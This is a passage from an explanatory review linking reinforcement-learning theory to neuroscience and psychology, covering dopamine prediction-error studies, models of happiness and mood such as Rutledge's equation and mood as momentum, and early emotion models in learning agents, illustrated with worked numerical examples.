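Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with the TD error. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have arrived.

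Suppose the juice is a reward of 10 that arrives one step after the light, and γ is 0.9. Before training, every value is 0. After training, the light has a value of 10. The wait before it has a value near 0, because the light is rare and the monkey can't predict when it will come on.

| Event | TD error | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | Burst |
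| Juice, after training | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | No change |
| No juice, after training | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | Dip |

A neuron that only registered reward would keep firing at the juice and not respond to the light. In the corridor, the errors eventually vanished at every step, but here the error at the light persists because nothing predicts the light.

The dip comes more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the brain must keep track of how long it has been waiting. Schultz and colleagues gave every moment after the light its own adjustable weight in their model, but admitted that neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how the brain does this. When juice comes half a second early, the neurons fire a burst. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, point out that the neurons don't also dip at the usual time,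 although a simple TD model predicts that they will. In their own model, the brain clears its expectation once the reward arrives.

Other evidence fits the TD error more closely. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a multi-step task in which the expected total of future rewards was highest in the middle. The responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons followed this total, minus what earlier cues had led the monkeys to expect. An error based only on the next reward would not have included the later ones.

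### Making the neurons fire

A recording can show that firing matches the error, but not that the firing causes learning. According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017), experimenters long had no way to control dopamine neurons precisely enough to test whether it does. They can now do so with optogenetics, which uses genetic methods to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, so that brief flashes make them fire or stop.

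The best-known test uses an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound later added to the light, because the food is already predicted and there is no error to learn from. When Steinberg and colleagues made rats' dopamine neurons fire in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) say this confirmed a central prediction of the theory. They add that briefly silencing the neurons has the effect of a negative error.

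*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes a similar result in monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures, both followed by juice. After one of the pictures, the experimenters also stimulated the monkeys' dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer that picture, and their dopamine neurons responded to it more strongly.

*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) reports that dopamine activity in mice reflected the predicted value of a choice before the outcome and the prediction error after it. Changing the activity at the time of the outcome affected what the mice learned, but changing it earlier did not. The TD account predicts this because the agent learns from the error.

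It is less certain that the animals learn values. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons helped rats learn which events follow which, but the cues gained no value of their own. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues gave rats a reward followed by a cue. Silencing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevented the rats from learning how the two were related. Both papers treat dopamine as a more general teaching signal than the TD error, one that can also train a model of the world.

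Dopamine neurons also seem to receive information from such a model. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to cues that had never preceded a reward but whose value the rats could infer. For example, an animal that learns that a tone leads to a light, and later that the light leads to food, can infer that the tone leads to food. A model-free agent would have to hear the tone again before it could update the tone's value.

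### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The ordinary TD error is a single number, so all dopamine neurons should signal the same thing about whether a reward was better or worse than expected. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that some neurons can signal "better" while others signal "worse" for the same reward, and that these differences let the brain learn a range of possible rewards, as distributional reinforcement learning does.

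A small change to the learning rule, giving positive and negative errors different weights, would produce such a range. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. If both kinds of error have equal weight, the prediction V settles at 5. If positive errors count three times as much, it settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. If negative errors count three times as much, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 then falls 2.5 below the optimistic prediction and 2.5 above the pessimistic one.

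Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When they received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Responses to the 50% smell were significantly optimistic in 10 of 31 neurons and significantly pessimistic in 9. If all the neurons had shared one prediction, only about 3 would have appeared optimistic or pessimistic.

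These differences were consistent from trial to trial, so random noise can't explain them. The neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors also tended to need a larger reward before they fired above their usual rate, as the theory predicts. Most of the mice had too few recorded neurons to analyze separately, but the mouse with the most recorded neurons had both kinds. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar pattern in single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area.

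### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, rather than carrying a prediction error. In their account, an animal learns by looking back in memory from a reward to what came before it, instead of starting from a cue and learning what follows, as in TD learning. If a cue comes before rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal infers that the cue causes them.

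The animal can turn this backward association into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose 100 short periods contain 20 cues and 10 rewards, and a cue comes before every reward. The chance of a reward after a cue is then 1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

In simulations, this model also reproduced blocking and the effects of the size and probability of reward. The classic results therefore fit both theories, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the theories' predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice, where many researchers expect dopamine to match the TD error.

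In the first test, mice that had never tasted sucrose received drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The TD error should be largest at the start and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sucrose in that setting. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth did not seem to come from gradually learning that sucrose was good.

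In another test, the mice learned that a sound came 3 seconds before sucrose, and the experimenters then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. If the reward is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9 per second, the value of the sound should drop from about 7.3 to 3.9. The mice soon learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. The response also continued well after the experimenters had stopped giving sucrose and the mice had stopped licking in anticipation.

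Supporters of prediction errors have responded with experiments. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) discusses one by Qian and colleagues, who weakened the link between a cue and a reward by adding rewards. Added rewards with no cue weakened the link more than those that followed a different cue. This is hard to explain if the animal learns only by looking back at what came before each reward, because the original cue is missing before the added rewards in both cases. The 2026 paper responds that the mice may have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would protect the link when every reward followed a cue.

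Another 2026 paper in favour of backward learning, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, reports that the amount animals learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Giving more rewards over a fixed period therefore does not produce more learning. Standard TD models do not predict this. A modeller could make the learning rate proportional to this time, but would then need to explain why the two are proportional.

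Dudhabhate and Costa, writing in May 2026, say the TD theory of dopamine will probably be either greatly improved or abandoned. They also describe a third possibility, in which dopamine carries prediction errors about much more than value. For instance, dopamine neurons can respond when an animal expects one reward and gets a different one of similar worth. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the brain still learns which cues are promising, but not the way a TD agent does. Emotions could then do a similar job to value estimates even though the brain computes them differently.

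### Novelty, threat and movement

Not all dopamine activity looks like a TD error. In the 1997 monkey recordings, only 55 to 80% of the neurons showed the responses described above, and they also fired at new objects, usually only the first few times the objects appeared. In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found that new cues that predicted nothing also triggered dopamine release in mice, and that the release faded with repetition. One can fit this into the TD account by treating novelty as rewarding, as the exploration bonus in Dyna-Q+ does, but the cues had not led to food or any other ordinary reward.

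Responses to threats are harder to explain this way. Schultz and colleagues found that puffs of air to a monkey's hand did not produce the usual burst of firing in dopamine neurons, and concluded that these neurons provide information about rewards but not about unpleasant events. Mollick and colleagues cite later evidence for separate groups of dopamine neurons that respond to unpleasant events in opposite ways. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) points out that dopamine neurons normally fire very slowly, so their rate can rise much further than it can fall. This makes it difficult for them to represent even a missing reward precisely.

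The activity of other dopamine neurons changes with an animal's movements. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that dopamine neurons projecting to different parts of the brain have different patterns of activity, and that those whose activity best matches the TD error run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Some theorists therefore propose that the brain has several value functions, each with its own dopamine neurons.

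Even in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be 0. The TD theory can explain this if the animal's value estimates climb too steeply near the goal. In the corridor, estimates of 4, 6 and 10 instead of the true 8.1, 9 and 10 would give errors of 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 and 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3. Assumptions like this keep the theory consistent with the data but make it harder to refute.

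### Where the brain might keep its values

If the brain computes TD errors, it also needs value estimates. Dabney and colleagues found a possible source beside the dopamine neurons, in cells that release the inhibitory chemical GABA and seem to carry predictions of reward. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* (2022) lists other areas where researchers have reported value signals, including the amygdala, the striatum (which contains the nucleus accumbens), and the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes.

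The orbitofrontal cortex is the most disputed of these areas. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons fired according to how much the monkey valued an offer, as inferred from its choices, regardless of where the offer appeared or which movement the monkey had to make. Many neuroscientists took this as evidence that the area represents the value of different goods on a common scale.

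Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv have argued that no brain area, including the orbitofrontal cortex, has to contain such a scale. A neuron's firing can correlate with value because it represents something else that varies with value, such as how much attention an option attracts. An animal might also learn what to choose without working out what each option is worth, much as GRPO trains a language model without a critic. In Mollick and colleagues' model, the orbitofrontal cortex instead keeps track of which particular reward is due and when.

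The amygdala has a role in both reward learning and emotion. In the same model, the amygdala learns which cues predict rewards and triggers the dopamine burst when a cue appears, while part of the striatum cancels the burst that an expected reward would otherwise cause. The amygdala is also central to research on how animals learn to fear a signal that comes before a shock. Researchers also study the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum in connection with both emotion and reward.

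This overlap is weak evidence that emotion and reward learning are one process, because a single brain area can contain cells that do different things. In Dabney and colleagues' mice, cells that carried value predictions and cells that carried TD errors lay in the same small part of the midbrain. A brain scan averages over many such cells. The evidence would be stronger if changing one process always changed the other, but experiments on pleasure have found a case where it does not.

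### Wanting without liking

Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues used these reactions to study rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats made no effort to get food and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips as normal rats do when the experimenters put a sugar solution into their mouths.

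In Berridge's terms, these rats had lost "wanting" but kept "liking". He thinks dopamine gives a cue or a reward incentive salience, a pull that makes the animal pursue it. He puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because neither state has to be conscious. Lip-licking is a sign that the rat reacts positively to the taste, but it can't show whether the rat feels pleasure.

*Putting desire on a budget* (2012) explains that dopamine has different roles in theories of learning, where it changes which values an animal learns, and in theories of incentive salience, where it changes how strongly the animal acts on values it has already learned. That paper and *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) suggest that dopamine could do both. An experimenter can separate the two effects by changing dopamine after learning is complete. If the animal's behaviour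 changes before it encounters the reward again, new learning can't be the reason.

On either view, the signal that trains or motivates an animal need not be the pleasure it feels. Evidence that dopamine neurons carry a TD error therefore does not show that a positive TD error feels good, even though a positive error and pleasure can both follow the same good news.

Measurements in people suggest that the relation to feeling is even more complicated. Kishida and Sands, in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, describe recordings of dopamine release in the human striatum during an investment game. When participants bet nearly everything they had, dopamine rose after better-than-expected results and fell after worse ones. When they bet less, this pattern weakened or reversed. A participant who makes a small bet before the market rises has gained money but missed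 a larger gain, and may well regret it. The ordinary TD error doesn't include what the agent would have received for a different action, but the dopamine response seemed to. Kishida and Sands think the dopamine system contributes to how people feel from moment to moment but can't explain those feelings on its own.

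## Which of these quantities best tracks how people feel?

When the agent in the corridor left C and received 4 instead of the 10 it expected, its reward was positive, its TD error was negative and the remaining value was 0. When psychologists have put people in similar positions and asked how they felt, the answers usually depended on how the outcome compared with what people had expected. The size of the reward often mattered too, as did the expected reward while people were still waiting. How much each of these mattered varied with the task and possibly with the wording of the question.

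### An equation for happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to gamble for money and rate their happiness. On each trial, participants chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. For example, they chose between a sure gain and a gamble for a larger gain or nothing, or between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger loss or nothing. The screen showed all the amounts, so participants had nothing to learn. After every two or three trials, they answered "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a cursor along a line.

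The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain amount, if the person took it. EV is the average outcome of the gamble, if the person chose that, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the actual outcome minus EV. w₀ is the baseline, and the other weights determine how strongly each kind of event affects happiness. Here γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, not the discount factor, and it makes older events count less.

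Suppose a person has a baseline of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a γ of 0.67. Her weights per pound are 4 for certain rewards, 3 for expected values and 6 for prediction errors. She takes a certain £1, then gambles twice on an equal chance of £4 or nothing, winning the first gamble and losing the second. Each gamble has an expected value of £2, so the prediction errors are +£2 and −£2.

| Trial | Effect at the time | Forgetting | Effect on the rating now |
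|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes £1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.67² = 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 2. Gambles and wins £4 | 3 × 2 + 6 × 2 = 18 | 0.67 | 12.1 |
| 3. Gambles and wins nothing | 3 × 2 + 6 × (−2) = −6 | 1 | −6 |

The equation predicts a rating of 50 + 1.8 + 12.1 − 6 = 57.9. If she had lost the first gamble and won the second, she would still have earned £5, but the predicted rating would be 65.8.

Rutledge and colleagues found that recent expectations and prediction errors explained people's happiness, while their total earnings so far did not. They replicated the result with 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in the scanner, activity in the ventral striatum, a target of dopamine neurons, correlated with prediction errors and later happiness ratings.

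The equation has held up fairly well. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, fitted it to ratings from 47 people. On average, it explained 39% of the variation in a person's ratings, and all three kinds of event had positive weights. The average γ was 0.67, so a rating reflected about five to ten past events. An independent team published a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), which mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's atlas of replications. Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, report that a model of this kind explained 53% and 55% of the variation in two further samples.

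It is less clear what the good fit says about prediction errors. For a gamble with outcome R, the last two terms in the example add up to

3 × EV + 6 × (R − EV) = 6R − 3EV

A higher expectation therefore makes the same outcome less pleasing, but by only half as much as the prediction error alone would imply. If the two weights were equal, EV would cancel out and happiness would depend only on the reward. One can read the result as a mixture of reward and prediction error, or as two prediction errors. On the second reading, choosing a gamble worth £2 produces a positive prediction error, like the light that signalled juice to the monkeys, and the outcome produces another.

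### A drug that raises dopamine

If dopamine carries prediction errors and prediction errors affect happiness, a drug that raises dopamine might change how people feel. *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2015) tested this with levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine. Thirty people played a similar gambling game after taking the drug and after taking a placebo. On levodopa, they took more risks to try to win large rewards. They were also happier after small rewards than they were on placebo, and about as happy as after large rewards.

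Happiness ratings in the study depended on past prediction errors, but levodopa did not simply strengthen that dependence, because its effect on happiness was limited to rewards. The drug also does not seem to improve mood in general. Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood in Healthy Human Volunteers*, tested two dose levels and found that neither changed positive mood. The two results are compatible if dopamine affects how people react to particular rewards and not how they feel overall.

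### Winning the race or winning the points

In the gambling game, winning an unlikely prize and winning a large one both produce large prediction errors. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the effects of probability and prize size. In the study, 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won. These amounts were random and unrelated to each car's chances of winning, which participants had to learn from earlier races. In one block of 80 races, the same car was always more likely to win, and won 80% of the time. In another, the car more likely to win changed every 20 races.

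A prediction error can be about probability or reward. Suppose a person thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. The probability prediction error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The reward prediction error is 40 − 0.8 × 40 = 8 points if the prize is 40 points, but only 2 points if the prize is 10. Only the probability prediction error helps her judge the car's chances in the next race.

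Happiness followed the probability prediction error more closely than the reward prediction error. In the stable block, a model using the probability prediction error explained 50% of the variation in happiness ratings, against 38% for a model using the reward prediction error with the same number of adjustable parameters. In the changing block, they explained 44% and 39%. The size of the prizes clearly influenced participants' bets but had little apparent influence on their happiness. Blain and Rutledge suggest that happiness reflects the information people need for learning, and they expect it would follow the size of the prizes if people had to learn that instead.

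A simpler model that used only the record of wins and losses, with no expectations, did nearly as well. It explained 57% of the variation in the stable block and 63% in the changing one, compared with 58% and 62% for Blain and Rutledge's model when it included the estimated chance of winning. A formal comparison favoured the model with expectations in the stable block but was inconclusive in the changing block. The evidence that winning mattered more than the amount won is therefore stronger than the evidence for prediction errors. The display may have made winning matter more, because it showed wins in green and losses in red.

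Happiness also didn't adjust to the changing block as learning did. People's bets depended more on the latest races in that block, and their estimated learning rate rose from 0.16 in the stable block to 0.47. If happiness used the same calculation, it should also have reflected fewer past races, but its forgetting factor hardly changed, going from 0.59 to 0.63.

### Three theories in one analysis

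*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate three groups of hypotheses that earlier experiments often failed to distinguish. According to the reward theory, people feel better the more reward they receive or expect. According to the prediction error theory, they feel better the more an outcome exceeds their expectations. According to the counterfactual comparison theory, their feelings depend on how the outcome compares with what a different choice would have given them. For example, an investor with a small gain may be pleased if other shares have crashed and annoyed if they have soared.

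All three theories predict that people prefer winning more to winning less, but they predict different patterns of effects across several quantities. For example, the reward theory predicts that the outcome affects how people feel and the earlier expectation does not, while the prediction error theory predicts that the two have equal and opposite effects.

In the worked example of a happiness rating, each pound of outcome raised the rating by 6 points and each pound of expectation lowered it by 3. These effects are the sum of a prediction-error pattern (3 for outcome, −3 for expectation) and a reward pattern (3 and 0). Ignoring the signs, prediction error accounts for 6 of the 9 points and reward for 3. Parr and colleagues did the same calculation with seven effects and all three theories.

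In their first study, undergraduates repeatedly chose between two abstract images and then saw what both images paid, from a loss of $5 to a gain of $5. The researchers recruited 101 students and analysed data from the 79 who met their quality criteria. Participants rated how they felt after choosing but before seeing the outcome on a third of the trials, and after seeing the outcome on another third.

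The second study recruited 191 people online. Choosing an image now won or lost $2, and each image's chance of winning drifted over time. Participants also rated how the chosen image or its outcome made them feel, rather than how they felt in general.

| Theory | Share of the effects, study 1 | Share of the effects, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 18% | 71% |
| Prediction error | 50% | 4% |
| Counterfactual comparison | 24% | 9% |

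In both studies, the probability that all three theories explained part of the effects was more than 99%, but their relative importance differed greatly between the studies. Parr and colleagues had expected the new question to draw attention to the reward itself, and they think it accounts for much of the change. The payments and the learning task also changed, so the wording may not be the only reason. They conclude that their results do not establish which of the three theories matters most.

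In both studies, people rated their feelings after choosing an image but before seeing the outcome. They felt better when they expected more from the image, that is, when its estimated action value was higher. There was no clear evidence that they compared this with what they usually expected on a trial, as a TD error at the moment of choice would require. Their feelings seemed to follow value while they waited, and prediction errors became important once the outcome appeared.

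### Do feelings also train choices?

Parr and colleagues also asked whether feelings affect later choices. A standard Q-learning model of this task keeps a running average of the money each image has paid. The researchers added a second average, of how good each image's outcomes had made the person feel, and let both influence the next choice. In the first two studies, both averages predicted people's choices, and the money average had the larger effect.

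Those studies could not settle the question. Feelings depended partly on money, so the second average might only have been correcting errors in the first. The images also differed in how much they paid, which made any effect of money easier to detect.

A third study, of 421 people, separated the two. Before participants chose an image, a box on the screen showed a gain or loss of up to $2. They then had a 50% chance of receiving the amount in the box, whichever image they chose, and a 50% chance of receiving what their image paid, which was only −5, 0 or +5 cents. Suppose the box shows a gain of $2 and a person expects nothing from the image. The trial has an expected value of $1, so receiving 5 cents from the image is 95 cents worse than expected. If the box shows a loss of $2, the same 5 cents is $1.05 better than expected.

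People did feel worse about an image's payment when the box had offered more, and they became less likely to choose that image again. A model in which only money influenced choices could not reproduce this. All the images had the same chances of paying out, though the participants didn't know it, so the design favored neither money nor feelings. The average of past feelings now had a larger effect than the average of past payments (0.51 against 0.29 on a common scale). The direct effect of the box was small but consistent. Even the part of a person's rating that the model of feelings could not explain helped predict later choices.

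One objection is that people might judge each payment against the amount in the box, and this judgement might separately cause both the feeling and the next choice. The feeling would then have no effect on the choice. Parr and colleagues reply that an evaluation which determines how someone feels is an appraisal, and therefore already part of the emotional response. This reply works if emotion includes appraisal, as many psychologists hold, but it does not show that the conscious feeling, as distinct from the appraisal, influenced anyone's choice.

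In this model, a feeling acts much like a reward, in that it follows an action and makes that action more or less likely in future. The running average of past feelings acts as the value estimate. In the ratings people gave while waiting for an outcome, however, the feeling itself resembled a value estimate.

### Mood as momentum

The equation for happiness describes how recent events add up, but it doesn't explain why a feeling should carry over from one event to the next. Eldar and colleagues propose that mood helps people learn about changes that affect many situations at once. In their theory, mood represents momentum, or whether rewards in general have recently been better or worse than expected.

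Suppose an animal gathers fruit from many trees. After good weather, all the trees may bear more fruit, but if the animal learns a separate value for each tree, it has to discover this one tree at a time. A good mood speeds this up. Several pleasant surprises improve the animal's mood, and the mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster.

In a simplified example, the animal expects 5 fruits from each tree and now finds 7. Its learning rate is 0.5. Its mood starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new prediction error, and it perceives a reward as the number of fruits plus its mood.

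| Tree | Perceived reward | Prediction error | New expectation | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Without mood, the animal would expect 6 from each tree after one visit, but with mood its expectation for the third tree is already correct. At a fourth tree, the animal would perceive a reward of 10 and raise its expectation to 7.5, which is too high. This overshoot is useful if the amount of fruit is still rising, because expectations catch up sooner, but otherwise the animal will be disappointed.

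Eldar and Niv used a wheel of fortune to test whether mood affects how rewarding an outcome seems. Participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on the wheel, and then played a second set with similar chances of paying out. Among people who described their emotions as unstable, winners later preferred the second set and losers preferred the first, so both groups favoured the machines they had played in a better mood.

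Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020), in *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, found the same kind of preference in 64 healthy volunteers. The volunteers won and lost £7 to £9 on a wheel and learned about images that paid 3 pence. Half of them took the antidepressant citalopram for a week. The drug did not change how happy or unhappy the wheel made them, but it strengthened their preference for images they had learned about after a win. In the model that best fitted their choices, mood changed the perceived size of a reward. Michely and colleagues suggest this might help explain why antidepressants take time to work, since each good experience would improve mood slightly more than it would without the drug. The volunteers were not depressed, so the study did not test this directly.

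The same feedback could cause mood swings. In a bad mood, outcomes seem worse than they are, which lowers mood further until expectations fall low enough to match. Outcomes may then exceed these pessimistic expectations, and the cycle can reverse. Eldar and colleagues compare such swings with bipolar disorder. They also describe how optimism could lead to low mood. The optimistic learner described earlier, which gives more weight to positive errors, comes to expect 7.5 from a reward that averages 5, so its rewards fall short of its expectation by 2.5 on average, however long it continues. These are proposals about how mood disorders might arise, and evidence for the feedback in healthy people does not show that it causes such disorders.

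### Mood as integrated advantage

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2021), in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, offer another account, in which mood is a sum of the advantages of recent actions, with older actions counting for less. Mood would then reflect how well a person has been choosing lately compared with their usual behaviour.

Parr and colleagues tested a version of this idea for cases where people see both outcomes. Suppose the chosen image pays $5 and the other would have paid $1. If the person was 90% likely to make this choice, the average outcome, weighted by the chance of each choice, is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = $4.60. The advantage is the $5 minus this average, or $0.40. If the person was only 10% likely to choose that image, the average is $1.40 and the advantage is $3.60. For the same result, a surprising choice should therefore feel better than a habitual one when it works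 out and worse when it goes wrong. The advantage explained 15% of the effects on feelings in the first study and 4% in the second, where it made up nearly all of the small share attributed to prediction errors.

The two theories of mood can make different predictions when every tree bears more fruit than expected. The animal's prediction errors are positive, but no tree is a better choice than any other. If the animal knows what all the trees hold, its advantages are 0, so the integrated advantage theory predicts that its mood will not improve, while the momentum theory predicts that it will. An animal that sees only the tree it chose cannot calculate the advantage this way. If it uses its TD error as an estimate, as an actor–critic agent does, it will mistake good luck for a good choice, and both theories predict that its mood will improve. This could also explain why the spin of a wheel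 affects mood even though it involves no choice.

### Different emotions, different computations

Theories of mood explain whether someone feels good or bad, but not how unpleasant emotions such as sadness, anger and fear differ from one another. Aviv Emanuel and Eran Eldar argue in *Emotions as computations* (2023) that different emotions carry out different parts of learning and decision-making. In their scheme, pleasure and pain evaluate outcomes, while happiness and sadness help people learn what to expect. Contentment and frustration concern a person's own actions, and gratitude and anger concern other people's. Desire and hope help people plan for possible good outcomes, and fear and anxiety help them avoid bad ones.

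When the reward for leaving C falls from 10 to 4, for instance, an agent should learn to expect less from C. If a side door gives a reward of 5, the agent should also learn to stop going past that door. On Emanuel and Eldar's account, sadness corresponds to the first lesson and frustration to the second. Two equally unpleasant emotions would then affect behaviour differently.

Their proposal resembles appraisal theory, because each emotion depends on a particular evaluation of events. Under the proposal, these evaluations would come from experience, as an agent learns what to expect and which actions work. Moerland and colleagues thought appraisal theories explained the source of such evaluations poorly. Parr and colleagues similarly suggest that disappointment may depend on prediction errors and regret on comparisons with other choices. Neither Parr's group nor Rutledge's could test such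 distinctions properly, because their ratings ran only from bad to good.

### Exams, commuting and lottery wins

Exam results let researchers study expectations about outcomes that matter more than a few dollars. Blain and Rutledge cite a study in which students' emotions depended on the prediction errors from their exam results. A student who expected 60 and got 70 has a prediction error of +10, while one who expected 90 and got 80 has an error of −10. If only prediction errors mattered, the first student would be happier despite the lower mark.

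Other evidence from daily life is mixed. Eldar and colleagues describe studies in which people report at intervals during the day what they are doing and how they feel. People are usually happier when eating or talking to others than when working or commuting. Someone who makes the same commute every day should know what to expect, so prediction errors are unlikely to explain the low ratings. The journey may simply be unpleasant. Eldar and colleagues also report that happiness eventually returns to its usual level even after someone wins the lottery. That fits the prediction error theory, because a winner who is used to being rich is no longer surprised by it.

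Feedback can also affect mood without any change in wealth. In *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, researchers varied how hard the questions were and how often they told participants their answers were correct. Mood was higher in periods with more positive feedback.

### The limits of a happiness rating

All of these studies rely on what people say about their feelings. Participants might guess what the experimenter is looking for, or rate how well they are doing in the game instead of how they feel. Rutledge and colleagues argue that such guessing is unlikely to explain their results. In the 2016 study, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to give a rating that reflected five to ten past events, which left little time to work out the expected answer. Unpaid, anonymous phone users showed the same pattern as paid volunteers. These arguments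 are weaker against the possibility that people rated their performance, because they can do that quickly too.

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to rewards. The model in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* includes a separate term for the passage of time, so mood can rise or fall steadily over a session whatever happens in the task.

The stakes in these studies are usually small. Parr and colleagues acknowledge that playing for a few dollars in an online game probably produces weak and simple feelings. An equation that predicts reactions to such games may not predict grief or fear of a serious illness, and researchers cannot ethically cause those feelings to test this.

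A single scale also combines very different feelings. In their 2016 study, Rutledge and colleagues showed participants what another player had received. People were less happy when the two amounts differed, whether they had received less or more than the other player. The researchers described these effects as envy and guilt, although participants did not rate either feeling directly. Adding the two effects to the equation raised the share of variation it explained from 39% to 44%. The effects were unrelated across people, so they do not seem to come from a single dislike of inequality. People who were happier when the other player won gave away an average of 30% of their money in a separate task, compared with 10% for the rest.

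Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility in social decisions*, identified guilt more directly. Participants and their partners took turns choosing between a safe amount and a gamble for both of them. When the gamble went badly for the partner, participants' happiness fell further if they had made the choice themselves. This extra drop fits the usual meaning of guilt, but the researchers had to infer guilt from who had chosen, because someone who felt equally bad out of sympathy could have given the same rating.

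## How have researchers modelled emotions in learning agents?

Researchers can inspect every number in an artificial agent, whereas psychologists can't directly measure a prediction error in a person's brain. Since the early 1980s, researchers have labelled some of these numbers, such as value estimates and TD errors, as hope, fear or joy. Some wanted to make agents learn faster, while others wanted to build robots that people can understand or to test theories of emotion. Their models show that some quantities in a learning agent rise and fall much as emotions do, but the evidence for matching any one quantity with a particular emotion is weaker.

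### Bozinovski's network

In 1981 Stevo Bozinovski, who worked in the same research group as Barto and Sutton at the University of Massachusetts, designed a neural network called the Crossbar Adaptive Array. He wanted it to learn from delayed consequences without any external reward.

The network stores a grid of numbers, with a column for each situation and a row for each action. It uses each column in two ways. It compares the numbers in the column to choose an action, and it combines them into one number, its emotion towards being in that situation. After an action, the environment supplies only the next situation. The network then adds its emotion towards the new situation to the number for the action that led there:

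w(a, s) ← w(a, s) + v(s′)

Here w is the stored number and v(s′) is the emotion. The network begins with inborn emotions towards a few situations, because the process needs a starting point.

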